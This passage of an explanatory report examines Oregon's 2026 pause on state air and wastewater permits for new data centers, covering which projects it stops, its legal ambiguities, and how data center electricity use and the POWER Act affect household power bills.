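Most cooling water goes to city treatment plants. Kucinski named six cities with data centers connected to their sewers: Portland, The Dalles, Hillsboro, Hermiston, Boardman and Umatilla. The committee's summary of the same talk gives the number as 30, but the list of names is probably more reliable.

A data center connected to a sewer usually does not need a wastewater permit from DEQ. Instead, the city or sewer utility decides whether its treatment plant can handle the water and what the company must remove from it first. The utility must comply with its own DEQ permit.

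In Hillsboro that utility is Clean Water Services, which requires an industrial discharge permit for any business that sends it 25,000 gallons or more of wastewater a day, or water with pollutants of concern, according to its *Data Centers FAQs*. Inspections and a permit can take up to six months, according to its *Data Centers & Water Quality* (2026).

Data centers in the utility's area have so far reported that they recirculate their cooling fluid in closed loops and do not routinely discharge it. If so, their sewer connections mainly carry water from sinks and toilets, plus cooling fluid occasionally drained for maintenance. But the utility has relied partly on companies to report themselves, and in March 2026 it began a survey to find data centers that had not reported.

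#### Rivers and land

Whoever finally disposes of the wastewater, whether a company, a city or a port, needs a DEQ permit. The type of permit depends on where the water goes and how much there is. A general permit sets standard conditions for many similar facilities, while DEQ writes an individual permit for one site.

| Where the water goes | General permit | Individual permit |
|---|---|---|
| A river or other surface water | Up to 500,000 gallons a day | More than 500,000 gallons a day |
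| Land | Up to 25,000 gallons a day | More than 25,000 gallons a day |

Permits to discharge wastewater into rivers come under the federal Clean Water Act. DEQ told Cochran and colleagues that temperature and traces of metal were the main things to watch. Disposal on land, which usually means storing the water in lagoons and using it to irrigate fields, comes under state permits. For these, DEQ's staff check that the water will not pollute the groundwater.

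#### When a city or port needs a new permit

A city whose treatment plant has spare capacity can generally accept wastewater from another data center under its existing permit. It needs DEQ's approval if the added wastewater would put it over a limit in the permit, or if it has to change how or where it disposes of the water. It also has to renew the permit when it expires.

The Port of Morrow, near Boardman, for example, collects wastewater from the food processors, data centers and other businesses in its industrial park and spreads it on farmland. Its permit, Oregon DEQ's *Water Pollution Control Facilities Permit*, expires on 30 November 2027. In August and September 2024, the port submitted documents for a modification that would, among other changes, let it use more land. Oregon DEQ (2024) issued the modification on 25 October, after a public comment period, with conditions on the added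 land.

Changes to the Port of Morrow's wastewater permit can be expensive. An earlier modification effectively stopped the port from spreading wastewater between November and February, when crops are not growing. The port expected to spend up to $200 million on treatment facilities and other improvements to comply. A data center that depends on the port does not hold the permit itself, but it could lose its way of disposing of wastewater if the port cannot renew or change the permit.

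Kucinski told the committee that his agency's biggest difficulty was getting information from data center companies. Some are reluctant to disclose where their water comes from, how often they recirculate it and what they add to it, and DEQ cannot finish its review without those details. New ownership arrangements have also slowed permitting, such as proposals in which the company would own the land and the treatment system while the city held the permit.

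### Data centers that need neither permit

Whether a data center needs an air permit depends on its backup power. In the template's list of permitted activities, "Emergency Power Generation" has a category number, but "Data Processing" does not. A data center that relies on batteries for backup may therefore not need an air permit, and the same is probably true of a small telecommunications site with only one or two generators.

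A data center can avoid needing its own DEQ wastewater permit by using a closed cooling loop or connecting to a city sewer. This is common, so the air permit matters more for most large projects. A campus with batteries for backup power and a city sewer connection might need neither permit. Verrus's proposed campus in Salem could be an example, if it uses batteries and the city's treatment plant can take its wastewater without a change to the city's permit.

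## What the October letter stops and what it leaves

In her letter of 9 October, Kotek told Feldon to withhold four kinds of pollution permit from new data centers. McNamara (2026) lists them in *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line*. Two belong to federal programs that DEQ runs in Oregon, and two to state programs.

| Permit | What it covers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Air Contaminant Discharge Permit | Smaller sources of air pollution, including backup generators at data centers | State |
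| Title V permit | Major sources of air pollution | Federal |
| National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) permit | Wastewater released into rivers and other surface water | Federal |
| Water Pollution Control Facilities (WPCF) permit | Wastewater stored or spread on land | State |

The Air Contaminant Discharge Permit matters most, because nearly every large data center needs one for its diesel generators. Withholding Title V permits has little effect for now, since Oregon DEQ (2026) counts no data centers among the state's major sources. It would affect a future campus whose generators put it over the 100-ton threshold.

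OPB reported that the pause applies to "all" air and water permits for new or expanding data centers. Kotek's office later referred to "certain" permits in a statement quoted in OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026). Both descriptions can be right because the order concerns only new and expanding data centers. Existing ones can keep running, and DEQ should still be able to renew permits for those that are not expanding.

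It is less clear whether the pause covers changes to a permitted site that don't enlarge it. Amazon, for example, has asked DEQ to approve new locations for generators, and another operator might want to replace old engines with cleaner ones. Either change could require a new or modified permit without adding a data center.

### City and county wastewater

Kotek's instruction on city and county wastewater permits seems stricter than the one on data centers' own permits. OPB reports that she told DEQ to stop *issuing* permits to data centers but to stop *processing* applications from cities and counties that want to renew or modify a wastewater permit to accommodate data centers. If OPB's wording follows the letter closely, DEQ staff would have to stop work on a city's application immediately, whatever stage it had reached.

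The phrase "to accommodate data centers" is easy to apply when a city wants to enlarge its treatment plant for a new Amazon campus. Renewals are harder, because the permits of the six cities whose sewers serve data centers also cover wastewater from homes and other businesses. A broad reading would require DEQ to hold up a city's entire renewal because some of the wastewater comes from a data center, while a narrow reading would hold up only a renewal that made room for a new data center.

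Under the broad reading, a city would still keep its permit. Under Oregon's administrative procedure law, an expiring license stays in force while the agency considers a renewal application, as long as the holder applied on time. But the city would have to stay within its old limits, so it could not take on a data center that needed higher ones.

It is also unclear how the letter applies to ports. The Port of Morrow, which spreads wastewater from data centers and food processors on farmland, is neither a city nor a county. If the port asked DEQ for more capacity to serve a new data center, the instruction on cities and counties would not literally apply, although Kotek plainly intended to stop that kind of growth. The port's current permit expires five months after the pause ends, so a routine renewal need not raise this problem.

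### The end date, the reasons and the missing threshold

The pause ends on 1 July 2027, the same date as the state-land pause. The state-land pause includes a provision for ending it sooner. News reports on the October letter mention no such provision, but Kotek could presumably withdraw her instruction at any time.

Kotek gave two reasons for delay in the passage that both OPB and The Corvallis Advocate quote. She wanted to "evaluate and digest recommendations forthcoming from the Advisory Committee" and to make room for reforms in the 2027 legislative session. She did not argue there that generators were breaking air quality standards or that DEQ's permits were too weak, though McNamara notes that she had often raised concerns about the industry's use of resources. Her office later added a political reason, that Oregonians "expect thoughtful, responsible decisions about data center development."

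The committee had made no recommendations when Kotek wrote the letter. It had held seven fact-finding meetings and, in mid-September, published a 20-page paper of "preliminary learnings and questions". The Corvallis Advocate called the paper a departure from the cost-benefit analysis the committee was supposed to produce. The public could comment on the paper until 24 October. With the final report arriving on 2 December, Kotek had about seven months to use it before the pause ended.

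The reports that quote the letter don't mention a definition of a data center or a minimum size. By contrast, Hillsboro's moratorium applies only where the data center accounts for more than a set share of a site's floor area, construction value or electrical capacity.

Oregon's permit rules therefore separate most small sites from large ones. A small telecommunications site with one or two generators probably needs no air permit, so DEQ has nothing to withhold. Mixed sites, such as a chip factory or a hospital with a large server room and many generators, are harder to classify. DEQ's permit template classes the generators as emergency power regardless of what they supply, so the permit category does not show whether a site is a data center. Staff have to judge that from the rest of the application.

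They still have more information than the transportation department had in September, because a company applying for an air permit has to describe the facility. The transportation department had to guess whether a fiber cable was "data center-related".

### The update Kotek was answering

The letter was Kotek's reply to DEQ's 6 October update on air permitting. OPB obtained both documents from her office and posted the update under the file name "DEQ Permitting Improvements".

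DEQ had been working on those improvements for at least a year. In November 2025, it told a legislative committee that it wanted to make permitting faster, more consistent and more transparent. It had set up new permit teams and an online application system, extended certain permits from five years to ten, and written the template for data center permits. The shorter route for data centers with cleaner generators was part of the same effort. A company that qualifies pays no fee for a modeling review but still has to submit an analysis of its main pollutants for DEQ to keep on file.

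Three days after DEQ wrote to the governor about improving its air permits, she told it to stop issuing them to data centers. Her reply also covered water permits, which were outside the subject of DEQ's update. No exemption for cleaner generators appears in the news reports, so a company that agreed to pay almost twice as much for each generator apparently has to wait as long as one that installs the standard model.

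### An order, not a request

Kotek's letter directed DEQ to pause permits, and DEQ has treated it as binding. OPB and the later statement from Kotek's office both used the word "directed," and The Corvallis Advocate called the letter an order. DCD's headline says that Kotek "asks" the regulator to pause permits, which is too weak.

The same statement describes the permits as "within the agency's administrative authority". That wording fits Kotek's position that she cannot ban data centers herself. She relied on DEQ's control of its own permit work and claimed no power over private land or a city's zoning decisions. The courts now have to decide whether a governor can use that control to hold up a whole industry's applications.

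### How DEQ applies the pause

DEQ staff still work on draft permits for data centers, but they stop when a draft reaches the public comment stage, according to agency spokesperson Antony Sparrow in OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026).

A company can therefore still apply, submit its emissions inventory, answer DEQ's questions and go through the toxics review, but it cannot get the permit. It is unclear from Sparrow's account whether DEQ will publish new drafts and collect comments during the pause or hold them until July. Publishing them would save time, because the comment period would already be over when staff resumed work.

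The pause lasts 265 days, but a company loses only the days between when DEQ stops work on its application and 1 July, so the delay depends on how far the application had progressed.

| When the draft reaches public comment | Wait until 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|
| By 9 October 2026 | 265 days |
| 1 January 2027 | 181 days |
| 1 April 2027 | 91 days |
| 1 July 2027 or later | None |

Many early applications could fall in the last row. The toxics review of Amazon's PDX-4 in Boardman took 538 days, about twice the length of the pause. A company that began a review of that length in October 2026 would still be under review when the pause ended, and might lose no time. Companies that had nearly finished their reviews lose the most time.

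These waits are minimums. DEQ could have a queue of finished drafts in July, and if the Legislature changes the rules before then, companies might have to redo parts of their applications. A company deciding whether to invest in a site may worry more about new rules than about a few months' delay.

Sparrow's account also differs from that of the pause's opponents. The City of Umatilla and Umatilla County have asked a judge to make DEQ resume processing data center applications, but the agency says it never stopped processing those in the early stages.

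### Which projects have to wait

Five questions decide whether the pause holds up a particular project, and for how long.

1. **Does the company already hold the DEQ permits for what it wants to build?** If so, it can go ahead. The order concerns permits that DEQ has yet to issue, and nothing in the news reports suggests that Kotek told the agency to revoke any.
2. **Is the project a new data center or an expansion?** The pause applies to both. An operator that puts newer servers into an existing building, without adding generators or exceeding its wastewater limits, should need nothing new from DEQ.
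3. **Will it have enough generators to need an air permit?** Nearly all large data centers will. A small site or one that relies on batteries may not.
4. **Where will the cooling water go?** A company that wants to discharge into a river or onto land needs a permit that DEQ is withholding. If the water goes to a city sewer, the project can proceed as long as the city has room under its existing permit. If the city has to change its permit first, the data center has to wait with it.
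5. **How far has the application got?** This determines the length of the wait, as in the table above.

A project must meet both air and water requirements, so a data center with an ideal sewer connection still cannot open if it has a hundred diesel generators and no air permit.

The pause may not cover general permits. A company using one registers under a document that already exists, so DEQ might not regard the registration as issuing a permit. Slides from the State of Oregon (2026) list one general permit for small discharges to land (number 2501) and another for cooling water released into rivers (number 100-J). The same uncertainty applies to stormwater, because federal rules require an NPDES permit for runoff from construction sites of an acre or more, and Oregon usually handles this through a general permit too. If the pause covers stormwater registrations, it stops almost any sizable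 new data center, including one with no generators. It is unclear what DEQ has decided.

#### Amazon's proposal in Boardman

Amazon's proposed hyperscale data center in the Boardman area is the clearest case of a project that has to wait, because it is new and Amazon needs an air permit to build it. Sierra reported that DEQ opened a public comment period on that permit in early September, about a month before Kotek's letter. So the application had already reached the point where staff stop work, and Amazon stands to lose most or all of the 265 days.

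The project also shows how much further the October letter went than the state-land pause. In September, local officials told Sierra that Kotek's announcements were unlikely to slow the projects planned near Boardman. Jim Doherty, a former Morrow County commissioner who wants the state to clamp down on the industry, also doubted that the state-land pause would have any effect there. They had good reason, since Kotek's office told the Oregon Capital Chronicle in October that no state agency was considering a data center on state property. Amazon needed no state land for the project, but it did need an air permit, which gave Kotek a way to hold it up.

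Besides the petition with 700 signatures, residents had sent DEQ dozens of comments asking for an in-person hearing. The pause gives the opponents among them a delay but no decision on their objections. Amazon's application remains open, and it is unclear whether DEQ will hold a hearing before July. Oregon Rural Action, the campaign group that publicized the petition, said only that the pause "could impact" the project.

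#### Projects that can go ahead

A company that already has an air permit and a sewer connection for a half-finished building can finish construction, install the generators its permit allows and open during the pause. If the permit covers a whole campus, the company may be able to put up several more buildings without returning to DEQ.

The seven or more sites that Hillsboro's moratorium exempts probably include projects of this kind. The city's exemption doesn't apply to DEQ permits, so a developer who applied to Hillsboro before the July vote and still lacks an air permit has to wait for the state. Kotek's order, as OPB and others describe it, doesn't exempt pending applications.

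Verrus's proposed campus in Salem could avoid the pause in a different way. The project is new, and no DEQ permits for it appear in the public record, but it may not need an air or wastewater permit because it would use batteries for backup and connect to the city sewer. Only the stormwater rules would then require the project to go through DEQ. Salem's own moratorium may be the bigger obstacle.

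Other companies could switch to batteries to get around the pause. Few are likely to do so for a delay of nine months or less, since they would have to redesign their backup systems and persuade customers to trust them.

#### How many applications are on hold

It is unclear how many applications DEQ has stopped. OPB's November article on the court petition gives no number. Wirkkala and colleagues counted 32 facilities as planned or under construction, but that is a poor estimate of stopped applications because some of those facilities already have permits and others may not have applied.

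Older figures suggest that few of the applications are for new campuses. Daily Tidings' *Oregon Pauses New Data Center Projects on State Land Through July 2027* counts more than 40 data centers "permitted or proposed" as of 2025, with about 6,000 megawatts of backup generators. DEQ counted 39 campuses with permits in July 2026, with slightly more generator capacity. If both counts are of campuses, only a handful of proposed campuses were still waiting for a first permit, and many of the applications on hold would be for expansions. This inference is rough because companies may have proposed new campuses since 2025.

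### Is it a de facto moratorium?

A moratorium is a temporary ban on approving a kind of development. It is "de facto" when a government has not banned the development but withholds something that builders need. By that definition, the permit pause is a de facto moratorium on most large data centers. OPB wrote that the pause would stop "most data center development", which is more careful than DCD's headline. Kaleb Lay, Oregon Rural Action's policy director, said that "everything" would pause if DEQ carried out the order as the group expected.

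Some data center development can continue during the pause. Companies can keep building under permits they already hold, and existing data centers can add servers in empty rooms. Small sites can open if they fall below the permit thresholds. Utilities can keep planning substations and signing contracts to supply new campuses, although a power line that crosses state property could fall under the pause on state land.

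Cities and counties can also keep approving projects. Washington County's land use code has no specific rules for data centers, and officials would have to approve an application that met the county's criteria, according to Daily Tidings' *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*. DEQ cannot issue an air permit without a finding that the project fits local land use rules, so a company could use the months until July to get its local approvals.

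Washington County's commissioners have used the same label for a much weaker measure. They agreed to draft a resolution acknowledging public concern about data centers and called the result "a de facto moratorium", even though the county would still have to process a valid application. The term fits Kotek's order better, because DEQ is refusing to issue permits.

Hillsboro's formal moratorium takes effect at an earlier stage than the state's pause, blocking new land use applications before a developer can get local approval. It applies to large data centers whether their backup power comes from diesel or batteries. In Hillsboro, a campus with battery backup like the one Verrus has proposed might therefore avoid the state's pause but not the city's moratorium. In Morrow County, which has no local moratorium, the same campus might face neither restriction.

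The lawyers for Umatilla and its county, who represent one side in a lawsuit, call the pause a "categorical suspension", and the phrase describes DEQ's practice fairly well. DEQ holds back a finished draft permit because the applicant is a data center, even if the emissions meet every standard. A factory with the same generators could still get its permit.

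## Electricity supply and household bills as reasons for the pause

News outlets quoted no argument about electricity from Kotek's October letter, but she had been making one for months. At a press conference in the summer of 2026, she said that data centers were a major reason for unprecedented growth in electricity demand. Families and small businesses "shouldn't be left picking up the tab" for the new power lines and substations, according to her remarks in the Oregon Governor's Office's *POWER Act Press Conference Remarks*. Oregon risks running short of power, although data centers are only one of the causes. Whether other customers pay the costs of serving data centers depends largely on the utility.

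### How much electricity data centers use

Wirkkala and Ferreira estimated that Oregon's data centers used 14.0 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 1,600 megawatts. In its final report, their team put the industry's share at about 23 percent of the electricity sold in the state that year, according to OPB's *Oregon data centers by the numbers* (2026). The share was about 3 percent in 2015. The team also estimated that data centers accounted for about 96 percent of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026).

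Data centers have become larger as well as more numerous. Those that opened between 2021 and 2025 have, on average, more than three times the computing power of those from 2010 to 2015. Newer data centers use a smaller share of their electricity for cooling, but the savings have been small compared with the growth in computing.

Other published shares differ from 23 percent, mostly because researchers counted different buildings. A Harvard-led study put Oregon at 18.6 percent, the highest of the states Fortune lists. Its researchers counted only hyperscale data centers they could verify, so they probably left out many of the rental buildings in Hillsboro. They compared the result with 2024 sales. The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy* (2026), an article on the advisory committee's December report, gives "a quarter", which looks like 23 percent rounded up.

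The Harvard team, like Wirkkala and Ferreira, estimated consumption from installed capacity, so none of these figures comes from electricity meters. If operators use 10 percent more of their equipment than the researchers assumed, the total is about 10 percent too low. Better data is hard to get because federal surveys report electricity sales only for broad groups such as residential and commercial, not for data centers. Edith Bayer of the Oregon Department of Energy told the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee in May that the state also lacks complete figures and pieces together data from several agencies, according to the committee's *Session 4* (2026). Still, an error large enough to make the industry a minor user of power seems very unlikely.

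Wirkkala and Ferreira expect data centers to use 24.8 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Their slides compare this with the state's total demand in 2025, of which it is about 41 percent. Data centers' share of 2030 demand would be lower because the total will grow too, and would be about 35 percent if everyone else's use stayed flat. The estimate includes only projects the team could identify, and some of those may never get the power they need.

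According to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Oregon's POWER Act Delivers Lower Rates for Oregon Families and Businesses*, the Public Utility Commission reported that data center demand has grown even faster since 2021, by about 36 percent a year, and expects growth of about 14 percent a year through 2030. The commission regulates Oregon's investor-owned utilities, and its figures may cover only those utilities. Its forecast is close to Wirkkala and Ferreira's, which works out at 12 percent a year.

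### Why new supply is slow to arrive

The Northwest could be 9 gigawatts short of power by 2030, according to a study that 22 utilities commissioned from the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics. OPB's *Data center uncertainty is making power grid planning difficult, experts say* (2026) reports that this estimate assumes only modest growth in data centers. Much of the need has other causes, including population growth, economic development and the retirement of coal plants.

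Elaine Hart of Sylvan Energy Analytics, another consultancy, gave the advisory committee a similar account. She said data centers are a major cause of the short-term risk, but that heat pumps, electric vehicles and winter demand add to it, and that the size of the gap depends on the assumptions. The greatest danger is a cold spell lasting several days, when batteries that run for a few hours help little. In January 2024 the region came close to cutting off customers when low temperatures coincided with low water, limited gas supplies and transmission outages.

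New wind and solar farms could fill part of the gap if they could connect to the grid. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that also sells power from the Columbia River dams, owns 75 percent of the region's high-voltage network, according to *Oregon faced a huge obstacle in adding green energy* (Schick, 2025). Developers of 469 large renewable projects had asked to connect to Bonneville's system since 2015, and only one had succeeded. The others had given up or were still waiting for studies and upgrades.

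State permitting has been slow too. Opponents of a power line or wind farm can delay it for years through appeals, and Idaho Power spent nearly two decades trying to get approval for a line from Boardman to Hemingway, Idaho. Kotek called the state's handling of that project a "red flag". In late 2025 she issued two executive orders telling agencies to speed up renewable energy projects, partly by fast-tracking their permits. Lawmakers are also planning a state authority to finance transmission and hope to create it in the 2027 session.

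Kotek has told state agencies to issue energy permits faster and to stop issuing data center permits. The two policies are consistent if the aim is to let electricity supply catch up with demand, but nine months is a short time for that, given how long transmission lines take to build.

### How a large customer changes everyone's rates

A utility adds up what it spends on power plants, lines, fuel and purchased power, and its regulator divides the total among groups of customers. A data center increases both the total cost and the number of kilowatt-hours over which the utility can spread it. If every customer paid the same rate, a data center would lower that rate if it added less cost per kilowatt-hour than the existing average, and raise it if it added more.

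Suppose a small utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year and spends $100 million, of which $60 million goes to plants and lines and $40 million to fuel and purchased power. The rate is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month pays $80. Then a data center arrives that needs 500 million kilowatt-hours a year.

If the utility has spare plants and lines, it might spend another $20 million on power and $5 million a year on a connection. The data center then helps pay for plants and lines that the other customers were paying for alone, so their bills go down. If the utility has no spare capacity, it might need $50 million a year for new plants and lines, plus $30 million for power at a higher market price. At the common rate of 12 cents, the data center pays $60 million of the $80 million in added costs, and the other customers pay the remaining $20 million.

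| Situation | Yearly cost | Kilowatt-hours sold | Rate | Monthly household bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $100 million | 1.0 billion | 10.0 cents | $80 |
| Data center arrives, spare capacity | $125 million | 1.5 billion | 8.3 cents | $67 |
| Data center arrives, utility has to build | $180 million | 1.5 billion | 12.0 cents | $96 |
| Utility builds, data center leaves | $150 million | 1.0 billion | 15.0 cents | $120 |

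The last row shows what regulators call a stranded cost. The utility no longer has to buy power for the data center, but it still pays for the plants and lines.

The numbers are invented, and the changes are large because the data center is so big relative to the utility. But the Northwest has been moving toward having to build more capacity. Hart told the committee that the region's dams used to give it a surplus, which growing demand is now using up. The argument that data centers lower other people's bills was therefore probably stronger ten years ago.

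A regulator can prevent the increase by charging the data center the full $80 million, but this is difficult in practice because many customers use the same lines. The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board (CUB), a nonprofit that represents utility customers, fought over one such case with Portland General Electric (PGE), whose customers include Hillsboro's data centers. PGE's Hillsboro Reliability Project brought more power to the area at an estimated cost of $210 million. OPB's *Utility watchdogs accuse PGE of skirting new law* (2025) reports that the demand came mostly from data centers and high-tech plants such as chip factories. CUB's director, Bob Jenks, accepted that household air conditioning had pushed up demand on hot days but said this was no reason to charge households for lines built for data centers.

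In its brief to the commission, the Oregon Citizens' Utility Board (CUB) argued that PGE's rates let the utility shift data center costs onto other customers. PGE's bills had risen by nearly 50 percent in five years, and CUB found that data centers were one of the causes, according to OPB's *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity* (2026).

### The POWER Act

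The Legislature passed the POWER Act in 2025 to stop this kind of cost shift. It applies to Oregon's three investor-owned utilities: PGE, Pacific Power and Idaho Power. The commission must put data centers that use, or could use, 20 megawatts or more in their own rate class. It can then set rates in proportion to the cost of serving the class or assign costs directly to each data center. These data centers must also sign contracts of at least ten years with a minimum payment. The law expires in 2035.

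The commission applied it to PGE first. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026), dated 7 May, changed how PGE divides the cost of new power plants and transmission lines. More of that cost now goes to the groups of customers whose demand has recently grown, and a similar formula covers increases in the cost of power. Moser and Stevens (2026), in *POWER Act Implementation*, described the other main terms to the advisory committee:

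- Data centers pay for at least 90 percent of the capacity they request. One that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays for 90.
- Contracts run for 10 to 30 years, depending on the customer's size. A company that leaves early owes the minimum charges for the remaining years, plus the value of the local equipment PGE built for it.
- PGE may not connect a data center if the extra demand would put the utility in breach of the state's clean electricity law. The company has to wait until PGE has enough clean power, or pay for an entire new source itself and move ahead in the queue.
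- Data centers of 100 megawatts or more pay an extra cent per kilowatt-hour, mainly for energy efficiency work in homes that struggle with their bills. For a site drawing a steady 100 megawatts, that comes to about $8.8 million a year.

These terms address most of the problems in the example. The growth formula makes data centers pay more for new plants and lines, and the exit fee covers much of the stranded cost.

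The new rates took effect on 8 July. According to Samayoa (2026), in *Oregon approves PGE's 29.7% rate hike for data centers under landmark law*, PGE's data center customers pay 29.7 percent more on average, and residential bills fell by 1.3 percent, or about $1.91 a month for a typical household. The order limits the new customer class to data centers, and the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC Approves PGE Rate Updates Resulting In Higher Bills For Data Centers* (2026) lists other industrial customers among those whose bills fell, although Samayoa writes that the increase also applies to other large industrial users.

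The commission moved costs from about 963,000 customers to a few very large ones without reducing PGE's total revenue, so a steep increase for data centers produced only a small saving for each household. By Samayoa's figures, the typical bill is about $147 a month. If it rose by nearly 50 percent in five years, the increase was almost $50 a month, and the POWER Act has offset about 4 percent of that increase.

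That suggests data centers were a fairly small part of the rise in PGE's household bills, though the saving does not measure their full effect. The commissioners acknowledged that very large customers indirectly affect what everyone else pays for equipment and energy, and gave this as the reason for the one-cent surcharge.

The saving could also disappear soon. PGE has asked for another 4.8 percent in revenue, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Oregon PUC Approves Avion Water Rate Agreement* (2026), a page of the agency's press releases. PGE says it needs the money for work such as replacing old equipment and preparing for severe weather. If households got the average increase, the typical bill would rise by about $7. The commission expects to decide in June 2027, and any new rates would start by 4 July, three days after the permit pause ends.

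#### Pacific Power and Idaho Power

On 16 November the commission approved a different arrangement for Pacific Power, which serves more rural areas. The utility will sign a contract with each new large data center and charge it directly. According to Oregon CUB's *Agreement Reached on Pacific Power Data Center Protections*, a data center pays all the costs of the local wires, power plants and purchased power it needs. It pays for shared transmission lines in proportion to its use, so a 50-megawatt data center on a 100-megawatt line would pay half. It must also be able to reduce its demand when the grid is short of power.

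CUB called this the strongest such agreement with a for-profit utility so far but warned customers not to expect lower bills. Pacific Power serves only a few data centers, so there was little past cost to reassign. Many more companies are waiting to connect, and the terms should keep their costs off other customers' bills. The commission approved the terms less than three weeks ago, so it is too early to know how well they work.

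Idaho Power has no large data centers in Oregon, and the commission has set no terms for it.

### Utilities outside the POWER Act

Many of Oregon's largest data centers buy power from utilities that the POWER Act does not cover. Customers own these utilities, either as members of a cooperative or through a public utility district, and local boards set the rates. Umatilla Electric Cooperative in Hermiston, the most important of these utilities for data centers, serves parts of Umatilla, Morrow and Union counties. Its load has grown by more than 500 percent in a decade, according to States Newsroom's *Data centers are driving demand for gas from Northwest utilities, reports find* (2026).

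The cooperative's other members do not necessarily pay for Amazon's power, even though the cooperative is outside the law. Its chief executive, Robert Echenrode, told the advisory committee in June that large customers are responsible for the power they require. They also pay a delivery charge toward the cooperative's operations. He showed charts in which residential rates were lower than broader benchmarks and called the difference a "data center dividend" (Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee, *Session 5*, 2026).

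Sharing fixed costs with a very large customer could have this effect, as in the second row of the table. But low rates alone don't prove it, because consumer-owned utilities in the Northwest can buy cheap hydropower from Bonneville for their ordinary customers, which would keep rates low with or without data centers. Bonneville treats data centers as "new large single loads" and does not offer its lowest rates for them. This partly protects the cooperative's other members, because the data centers cannot use up the cheapest power. The members' main risk is that these safeguards depend on contracts and rates that the Public Utility Commission does not review.

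The larger gap is in climate policy. Oregon's 2021 clean electricity law requires utilities to cut emissions from the power they sell by 80 percent from a baseline by 2030, 90 percent by 2035 and 100 percent by 2040. It covers PGE, Pacific Power and the independent companies that sell electricity to large customers. The law requires consumer-owned utilities to report their emissions but not to reduce them, though a separate renewable energy standard can apply once they reach a certain size.

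Umatilla Electric has had to buy more electricity from gas and coal plants on the wholesale market to meet the new demand, States Newsroom reported. Bayer told the committee that a growing share of Oregon's electricity sales falls outside the clean electricity law. Her department has written that the state has no policy mechanism for the emissions from data center growth, according to Fortune. The advisory committee has since proposed that data centers use 100 percent clean energy, which would require new legislation.

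The cooperative's contracts also cannot fully shield other Oregonians from its data centers' effect on power costs, because the data centers draw on the same regional grid and wholesale market as PGE's customers. If a large power purchase for Boardman raises the market price on a cold day, a household in Portland may eventually pay part of the increase. The size of this effect is unclear.

### The industry's case that it pays its way

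Data center companies say they already accept terms that protect other customers. Ellen Zuckerman, who runs energy market development for Google in the Americas, told the committee that the company supports long contracts, minimum payments, collateral and exit fees. She also pointed to Google's work with Northern Wasco County's public utility district on shifting computing to reduce demand when the grid is strained.

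She considered the POWER Act a missed opportunity compared with Minnesota's approach. Google and the utility Xcel have proposed about 1,400 megawatts of wind, 200 megawatts of solar and 300 megawatts of long-duration batteries there. Minnesota's rules for large customers include 15-year contracts and a minimum payment of 80 percent, slightly below PGE's 90 percent. Google's proposal would add supply to the grid. Changing how PGE's costs are divided does not do that by itself, although PGE's queue does give companies a reason to pay for new sources.

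The Data Center Coalition joined a settlement in February that set out the structure of PGE's new rate class, then asked the commission to reconsider the order that followed. The commission rejected the request in part. In September, Oregon CUB expected the coalition to take the case to the Oregon Court of Appeals.

The claim that data centers pay their own costs is more credible for sites connecting now than for those PGE served before July. The commission raised rates for the earlier sites by almost 30 percent because it found they should cover more of the cost. The claim may have been true for longer at Umatilla Electric, but most of the public evidence comes from the cooperative itself. Jenks told the committee that data centers would not lower bills but might slow the increases if the state structured the rules correctly.

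### What a halt to pollution permits can do about it

The permit pause can at most delay growth in data centers' electricity use. It does not affect the 14 terawatt-hours they already use or the rates they pay for it. Wirkkala and Ferreira's forecast implies growth of about 2.2 terawatt-hours a year. If the pause stopped all of that growth for its full 265 days, data centers' annual use would be about 1.6 terawatt-hours lower at the end than it would have been without the pause, a difference of less than 3 percent of Oregon's electricity sales.

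The effect is probably much smaller, since the pause leaves existing permits alone. Permitted campuses have about 6,300 megawatts of backup generators, roughly four times the average power that all the state's data centers drew in 2025. Some of that capacity is reserve and some covers peaks in demand, but it suggests that many campuses could use much more electricity before they needed another generator. The pause also offers little protection against a cold spell this winter, because a data center without an air permit in October would have been unlikely to open in time.

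The pause also applies to projects based on their generators and wastewater, which don't reliably indicate their effect on the grid. A campus with batteries for backup could avoid the pause and still draw 100 megawatts. A company might also move its project to Washington or Idaho, where it would compete for much of the same regional electricity supply and transmission.

The POWER Act addresses household bills more directly than a pause does, and the commission has now applied it to both of the investor-owned utilities that have large data centers, so a pause adds little for their customers. The case for a pause is stronger at utilities such as Umatilla Electric. If the Legislature extends clean energy requirements to data centers there in 2027, a pause will have reduced the number of new campuses built under the old rules. That benefit depends on whether lawmakers apply the new requirements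 to projects that don't yet have permits, and on how many such projects there are.

PGE's queue fits the supply problem more closely than the permit pause does. The queue delays a data center only if there is not enough clean power for it, and the company building the data center can shorten the wait by paying for more clean power. Under the pause, that company must wait until July even if it has arranged all the power it needs.

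## Groundwater, water use and generator exhaust as reasons for the pause

The permits that DEQ is withholding regulate wastewater and exhaust, so environmental harm is a more natural reason for the pause than a shortage of electricity. But the environmental case is stronger on some points than others. Data centers take a large share of the water in The Dalles but much smaller shares where they compete mainly with farms or other industry. They probably cause only a small part of the nitrate pollution in eastern Oregon's groundwater. Their generators could badly pollute the air in a long regional blackout, but most of the generators that would cause this pollution already have permits.

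### How much water data centers use

Ivan Gall, director of the state's Water Resources Department, told the advisory committee that Oregon has limited data on data centers' water use (*Water Availability & Permitting*, 2026). His agency is the one most likely to have good statewide figures. In the ECOnorthwest study's chapter on water, Wirkkala and Ferreira also relied on partial information about cooling systems.

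The best figures on data centers' water use come from cities and the companies. Google's total for The Dalles is from Daily Tidings' *Google Data Centers Used 40% of The Dalles’ Water in Oregon*. Amazon Web Services (2026) published its total for Oregon, the City of Hillsboro estimated water use at about 14 sites it supplies, and Cochran and colleagues took Meta's figure from the company's environmental data.

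| Data centers | Year | Gallons | Share of the city's water |
|---|---|---|---|
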